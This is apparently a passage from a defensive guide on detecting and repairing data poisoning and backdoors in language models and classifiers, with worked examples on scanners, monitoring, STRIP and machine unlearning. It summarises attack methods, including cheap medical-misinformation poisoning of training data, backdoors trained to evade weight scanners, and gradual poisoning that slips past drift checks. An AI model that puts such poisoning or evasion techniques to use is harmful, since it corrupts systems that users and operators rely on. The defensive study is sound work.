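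*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that finds the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. When the attacker trained a model to hide from this method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but not overall. The method ranks some token first even in a clean model, so a tester should try that token in real prompts before drawing a conclusion.

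*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows why a buyer should ask how a scanner labels clean models as well as poisoned ones. The paper's scanner labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label produced no false alarms in this test, but the "suspicious" label did not distinguish the missed backdoor from a clean model, and the scanner cleared no models. The scanner was developed using these same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

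Scanning seems to be easier for some smaller components. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters for image generators by testing every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. For each type of attack where the researchers could make a matched comparison, it raised no false alarms on 120 clean adapters. Most fragments of a trigger, and tokens with similar meanings or spellings, also set off the backdoor, which gives the scanner more chances to find it. But an attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model can train the model to ignore such near misses.

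### What a clean result is worth

A clean result reduces the risk from the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, and says little about others. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has a backdoor, and that half of attackers would use the fixed-output kind in Microsoft's main test. The scanner missed five of 41 of those. If it finds none of the other kinds, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

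(0.5 × 5/41 + 0.5) × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.00056

or about one in 1,800. That is worth having for an inexpensive test, but it cuts the risk by less than half. A buyer who knows that the file came from a careful developer, and that nobody has altered it since, may have a stronger reason to trust it.

The buyer should ask which triggers, behaviours and model sizes the scanner's developers tested, and how many clean models they included. If their tests stopped at 14 billion parameters, a clean result for a model with 100 billion is much weaker evidence.

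A company with the necessary skills can also test the scanner by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the model, as in the test of fine-tuning, and scanning both the copy and the original. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, its clean result for the original is very little evidence that the original has no backdoor. If it flags both equally, it can't distinguish the altered copy from the original.

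The company should scan the exact version it plans to use, because further training can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the base model. If the scan finds nothing, the company should record the scanner's version and the model file's checksum. The record should state only that the scanner found no backdoor of the types it covers, since the model may still contain others. If one triggered failure could do serious harm, the company also needs to check live inputs and limit what the model can do.

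## Defining what correct behaviour looks like, and acting when it changes

If every scanner misses a backdoor, the first sign of it may be in the model's answers to real users, and somebody has to recognise those answers as wrong. ENISA lists "undefined indicators of proper functioning" among the vulnerabilities behind poisoning because a compromise is hard to identify when nobody has defined how the model should behave.

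An indicator is a measurement with an expected range that the team sets in advance. A company might expect its support chatbot to offer refunds in 3% to 5% of conversations. If the figure reaches 7%, someone has to find out why. Without the range, staff might dismiss the increase, because they can usually think of a harmless reason for it, such as a faulty batch of products.

ENISA recommends a dashboard of key indicators that includes sudden changes in the model's behaviour. It assigns this measure to monitoring, the last stage of a model's life, but the team has to start earlier, by recording baseline figures from a version it has good reason to trust. If those figures come from a poisoned model, the team will treat the planted behaviour as normal.

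### A fraud model with a hidden failure

Suppose a bank's fraud model checks a million payments a day and classifies 98% of them correctly. An attacker poisons its training data so that accuracy falls to 10% on 200 of those payments, all at one online shop.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all payments | 20,000 | 20,176 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 97.98% |
| Errors among the 200 payments | 4 | 180 |

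Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.02 percentage points. If errors occur independently, the daily total varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 140

The attack adds 176 errors, and chance alone produces a rise that large about one day in ten. Averaging over a month would make the change stand out statistically, but holidays, sales and new products also shift the monthly average. Among the shop's 200 payments, the standard deviation is only two errors, so a count of 180 errors is unmistakable. An alarm set at 13 errors for that shop would go off by chance about once in 12 years.

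Accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate. The bank may also not learn about a fraud until the customer complains weeks later, but it can see each shop's approval rate the same day. If the 200 payments are all fraudulent, that rate jumps from 2% to 90%.

The bank should choose which groups to watch by asking who would profit from a wrong answer. At $500 a payment, the 180 errors are worth $90,000 a day to a thief. For a support chatbot, the equivalent groups might be refund requests, password questions and answers that contain web links.

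A computer can watch many such groups at once, but nobody can list them all. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each payment, such as whether the card is new, combinations of five define about 496,000 groups. If each had 200 payments, an alarm at 13 errors would produce over 100 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 20 errors would cut that to about one a year and still catch this attack. But the computer can only combine facts that the bank records, and the attacker may use something else, such as an odd word in the payment reference. A group defined by a new trigger also has no history, because its first payment is the attacker's.

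### Medical errors that benchmarks missed

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar blind spot in the standard tests for medical models. The researchers worked with The Pile, a public training set. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up in about 4.5% of the documents. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered sets produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and on medical topics the researchers hadn't targeted.

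They then reduced the amount of poison. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that, for vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. The 4.8% is an increase while the 7% is a total, and neither article gives the rate for a clean model, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from them.

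The false articles were only 0.001% of the training data, but they must have made up a much larger share of what the models read about vaccines, which are a minor subject in a general collection. TechSpot also quotes an estimate that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, which assumes that the false articles' share of the training data has to stay the same. The number of samples needed for a backdoor barely grows with the size of the training set, but this may not hold for false claims without a trigger, because the model also learns from true statements on the same subject.

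On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones. This may be because, as in the fraud example, errors on a few cases barely change the overall score. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and five concern vaccines, getting all five wrong lowers the score by half a percentage point. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair the models.

A check on the models' answers worked better. The researchers' program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the stated relationship between them in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about four flags in five were correct. That proportion would be lower if harmful statements were rarer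 in real use than in the test. NYU Langone, where the research leader works, says the check runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

The graph is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's training data. It suits facts that can be stated as short relationships, but it can't flag an answer that misleads by leaving out a warning, because such an answer contains no false relationship. Someone also has to keep the graph up to date and control who can edit it.

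Benchmarks can also miss tampering with a finished model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

### What to record and compare

The bank might start with the four measurements below. The ranges are examples, and a real team would base its own on several weeks of normal operation.

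| Measurement | Expected range | If the result is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 fixed reference payments | 7 to 33 | Don't release the new version |
| Approval rate at each shop | Within 5 points of its eight-week average | A person reviews that shop's payments |
| Payments on which the old and new versions disagree | Under 0.5%, spread over many shops | Investigate any cluster |
| Share of new training samples from one account | Under 0.1% | Hold the batch back |

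The team should use the same reference questions for every version of the model and keep them out of the training data. The correct answers should come from people or an independent source, since answers from an earlier version of the model may already reflect the poisoning.

The number of questions a team needs depends on how large a change it wants to detect. If a planted falsehood appears in 80% of answers on a subject, five questions on that subject will almost certainly reveal it. If poisoning raises the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 15%, the team needs nearly 700 answers from each version of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team can therefore test many subjects for large changes but only a few for small ones.

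Comparing two versions of a model on the same inputs reveals more than comparing their average scores. Suppose the bank's old and new models disagree on 5,000 of a day's million payments. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about one would fall among the 200 payments at the attacker's shop. If the new model is poisoned, at least 176 fall there, and ranking shops by their number of disagreements would put the attacker's shop at or near the top.

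Comparing versions on last month's payments can't reveal a trigger that nobody had used yet. The bank can reduce this risk by running the old version beside the new one for a few weeks on a sample of live payments, without acting on the old version's answers. It should also keep one much older version as a fixed reference, because an attacker who shifts the model slightly at every update might never cause an alarming difference between consecutive versions.

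The NSA says teams need to verify and validate a model each time new data or user feedback goes into it. A model that retrains every night therefore needs an automatic test that can block the release.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

Some methods look for triggers in the inputs while the model is in use. STRIP, published in 2019, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and checks how the model's predictions change. If an ordinary picture of a horse is blended with one of a ship, the classifier's prediction has low confidence. A strong trigger often still works after blending, so the classifier still predicts the attacker's label with high confidence.

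STRIP measures this as the average entropy of the predictions,

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ · log₂ pₙᵢ

where N is the number of blended copies and pₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for copy n. If the model is split evenly between "horse" and "ship", that copy contributes 1 bit. If it gives "dog" a probability of 99% and one other class the remaining 1%, the copy contributes 0.08 bits. The team measures H on clean pictures beforehand and flags any input that falls below the usual range.

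STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and works on pictures of every kind. A backdoor that affects only pictures of horses may stop working once the horse is blended with another picture. Text is harder to blend than pictures. ENISA warns that STRIP may slow a system down greatly and may be infeasible for large datasets. For a million inputs a day, running the model on each input and 100 blended copies of it would require 101 million runs.

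ENISA recommends STRIP as a check before release and periodically afterwards. Before release, it can help only if the test inputs happen to include the trigger. It is more useful on live inputs, and a company could reserve it for decisions where an error would be expensive.

Reese and colleagues describe a broader version from a TrojAI team at Peraton. The team varies clean samples in many ways and records the range of the model's responses. When the system later receives an input, it varies that input too and rejects it if the responses fall outside the recorded range. This works for any type of model or data, but it is more accurate when the defender guesses the type of trigger correctly. Another TrojAI team blurred pictures before classifying them, because blurring weakens the fine detail that makes up many planted patches.

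### Telling an attack from ordinary change

Data drift, the normal change in a model's inputs over time, can make its results worse, as poisoning can. The NSA's rule for telling them apart is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong about both sudden and gradual changes. The NSA's own examples of drift include a company merger and a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, either of which could change a model's inputs overnight. An attacker who controls some of the data can also introduce poison slowly, and the poison in the fraud example barely changes the overall figures.

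More reliable evidence comes from running the current version and an older, trusted one on both the fixed reference set and a sample of today's inputs.

| Where results are worse than expected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both versions, on today's inputs only | The inputs have changed, or someone is using a backdoor that both versions contain |
| The current version only, on both sets | The latest training went wrong because of poison, bad data or a programming mistake |
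| The current version only, on today's inputs | The latest training added a weakness that the reference set doesn't cover, possibly a backdoor |
| Both versions, on both sets | Someone has changed the stored files or the test itself, because an unchanged model should repeat its earlier results |

The errors can also help distinguish drift from an attack. Drift tends to cause many kinds of errors, some of which harm nobody. If the errors are mostly in the same direction and benefit the same person, an attack is more likely. The team should also check who supplied the recent training data on that subject. Fifty new samples from a single account created a week ago are more suspicious than fifty from long-standing customers.

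Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can make poisoning worse. The NSA advises retraining regularly on current data, and some companies retrain automatically when accuracy falls. If poisoned samples caused the fall and more are arriving, the retrained model will learn from those too.

### What to do when an indicator moves

The first step is therefore to stop retraining, including any automatic updates from user ratings. The team should keep the suspect model, its training data and the logs, which it will need to find the cause. It should also tell the people who handle security incidents. ENISA lists failure to report an incident as a threat in itself, and a data scientist who sees a strange result may well treat it as an ordinary bug.

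Next, the team returns to the latest version trained before the suspect data arrived, which it can do only if it has kept that version's model file, settings and code. Before putting the old version into service, the team should run it on the inputs that went wrong, because the poisoning may have begun earlier than anyone thinks. An old fraud model will miss recent kinds of fraud, so if the problem affects only 200 payments a day, the bank could instead keep the current model and have staff review those payments until it knows more.

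The team then traces the bad samples to their source through its data records, removes them and retrains. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that defenders usually identify only part of the poison, and that retraining on data containing the rest can restore the backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 documents in a pretraining set and the team finds half, the other 250 may be enough to restore it. Removing everything from the same account or website is safer, though it discards some good data.

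### Why cheaper repairs disappoint

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular samples from a finished one, which they call machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method an exact list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

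In one test they poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 to make an image classifier worse at everything.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model from a teacher | 84.2% |
| Continue training the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
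| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned pictures | 10%, the same as guessing |

Continuing to train on clean data came close to full retraining here. But when the poison was meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture, this usually failed to remove it. Ordinary accuracy stayed high, so a company that checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. Other methods succeeded on one type of model or poison and failed on another, and none consistently matched retraining.

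Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean samples, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Poisoned samples also move the parameters in directions that clean samples don't affect, much as clean emails can't change a spam filter's weight for a word they never contain. The researchers checked both explanations only in simple models, where they could calculate the ideal result.

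Reversing the training steps does reach those directions, but it has no built-in stopping point. In the spam filter, it could push the invented word's weight from +3 past zero to a large negative value. It would also change the weights of ordinary words in the poisoned emails, which may be why it ruined the image classifier.

A team can check a removal method with a harmless test from the same paper. Before training, it adds a little random noise ξ to some samples and keeps a record of it. After asking the method to remove those samples, it calculates

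I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

for each one, where g shows how the model's loss responds to small changes in the original sample and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, the values average about zero. The tested methods mostly passed a common check for whether a model has seen a sample, but this one revealed traces that the common check had missed.

The largest language model in these experiments had only 355 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Later work has not found a dependable method either. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender knew every poisoned sample, and found that how well the methods worked varied greatly with the attack and its setting. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned samples, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

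TrojAI tested removal without giving the defender the attacker's data. Reese and colleagues score each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original rate) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before)

For a clean model, only the second part counts, because a repair shouldn't damage a model that had nothing wrong with it. The table gives results for image classifiers.

| Method | Attack success rate left | Accuracy of poisoned models on clean inputs | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
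|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune suspicious weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues print the last score as 0.97 in one place, but the other figures in the row are consistent with 0.94. Pruning, the only one of the three methods that changes the model, roughly halved the accuracy of clean models. The other two leave the backdoor in the weights and use a second network to examine each input. That network was trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and it compared each input with 300 reference pictures. Few companies have such a collection, and five poisoned pictures among the 300 raised the attack success rate from 18% to 26% in a related test.

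Other TrojAI methods change the weights. One, SEAM, trains a model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Its developers report better results than earlier defences on images and text. Reese and colleagues still conclude that a defender can't be certain the model is clean after any of these repairs.

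The newest papers on language models also report that backdoors are hard to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tried two removal methods on a backdoor in a model's embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers. Neither reliably removed it, which the paper attributes largely to the backdoor's location. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) notes that no current defence has been shown to remove backdoors consistently across different models and attacks. It proposes a single edit that deletes the backdoor's direction from the weights, similar to edits that remove a model's tendency to refuse. The edit protects four directions linked to refusing, since deleting the backdoor alone could also make the model less safe. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama models to study whether removing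 known triggers also weakens unknown ones, which would help a defender who has found only some of them.

### The price of starting again

Pipelines are more vulnerable when repair is expensive, because an attacker can spend very little and cause a great deal of work. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4,100 hours, which costs roughly $10,000 at $2.50 an hour. Pretraining a model ten times larger on ten times as much data costs a hundred times as much, about $1 million, but planting a simple backdoor in it takes almost the same number of documents.

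The expense also gives a developer a reason to wait, which leaves a model that may be poisoned in use. If the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is poisoned, retraining for $1 million makes financial sense only if a successful attack would cost more than $10 million. Customers may bear some of that loss, and the developer may not count their share.

An attacker can even target the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute specially chosen data and then ask for its deletion, making a fast unlearning method slow and compute-intensive.

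A company that only fine-tunes is in a much better position. Fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 25 million tokens costs less than $2 at these prices, so there is little reason to try unlearning when the poison is in the company's own data. It can go back to the base model, leave out the suspect source and train again the same day. If the base model itself is poisoned, retraining doesn't help and the company has to switch to another one.

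A developer that pretrains can reduce the retraining needed after a poisoning by adding its less trusted sources last and saving a copy of the model before each one, though late data may influence the finished model more strongly. A company with a narrow classifier can instead divide its data by customer account among many models that vote on the answer. If all the poison came from one account, the company then has to retrain only one model.

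A team should practise restoring an old version on an ordinary working day, whichever method it chooses, and time how long this takes. It should also decide who is allowed to order a restore at night or during a holiday, when the person who trained the model may be unavailable.
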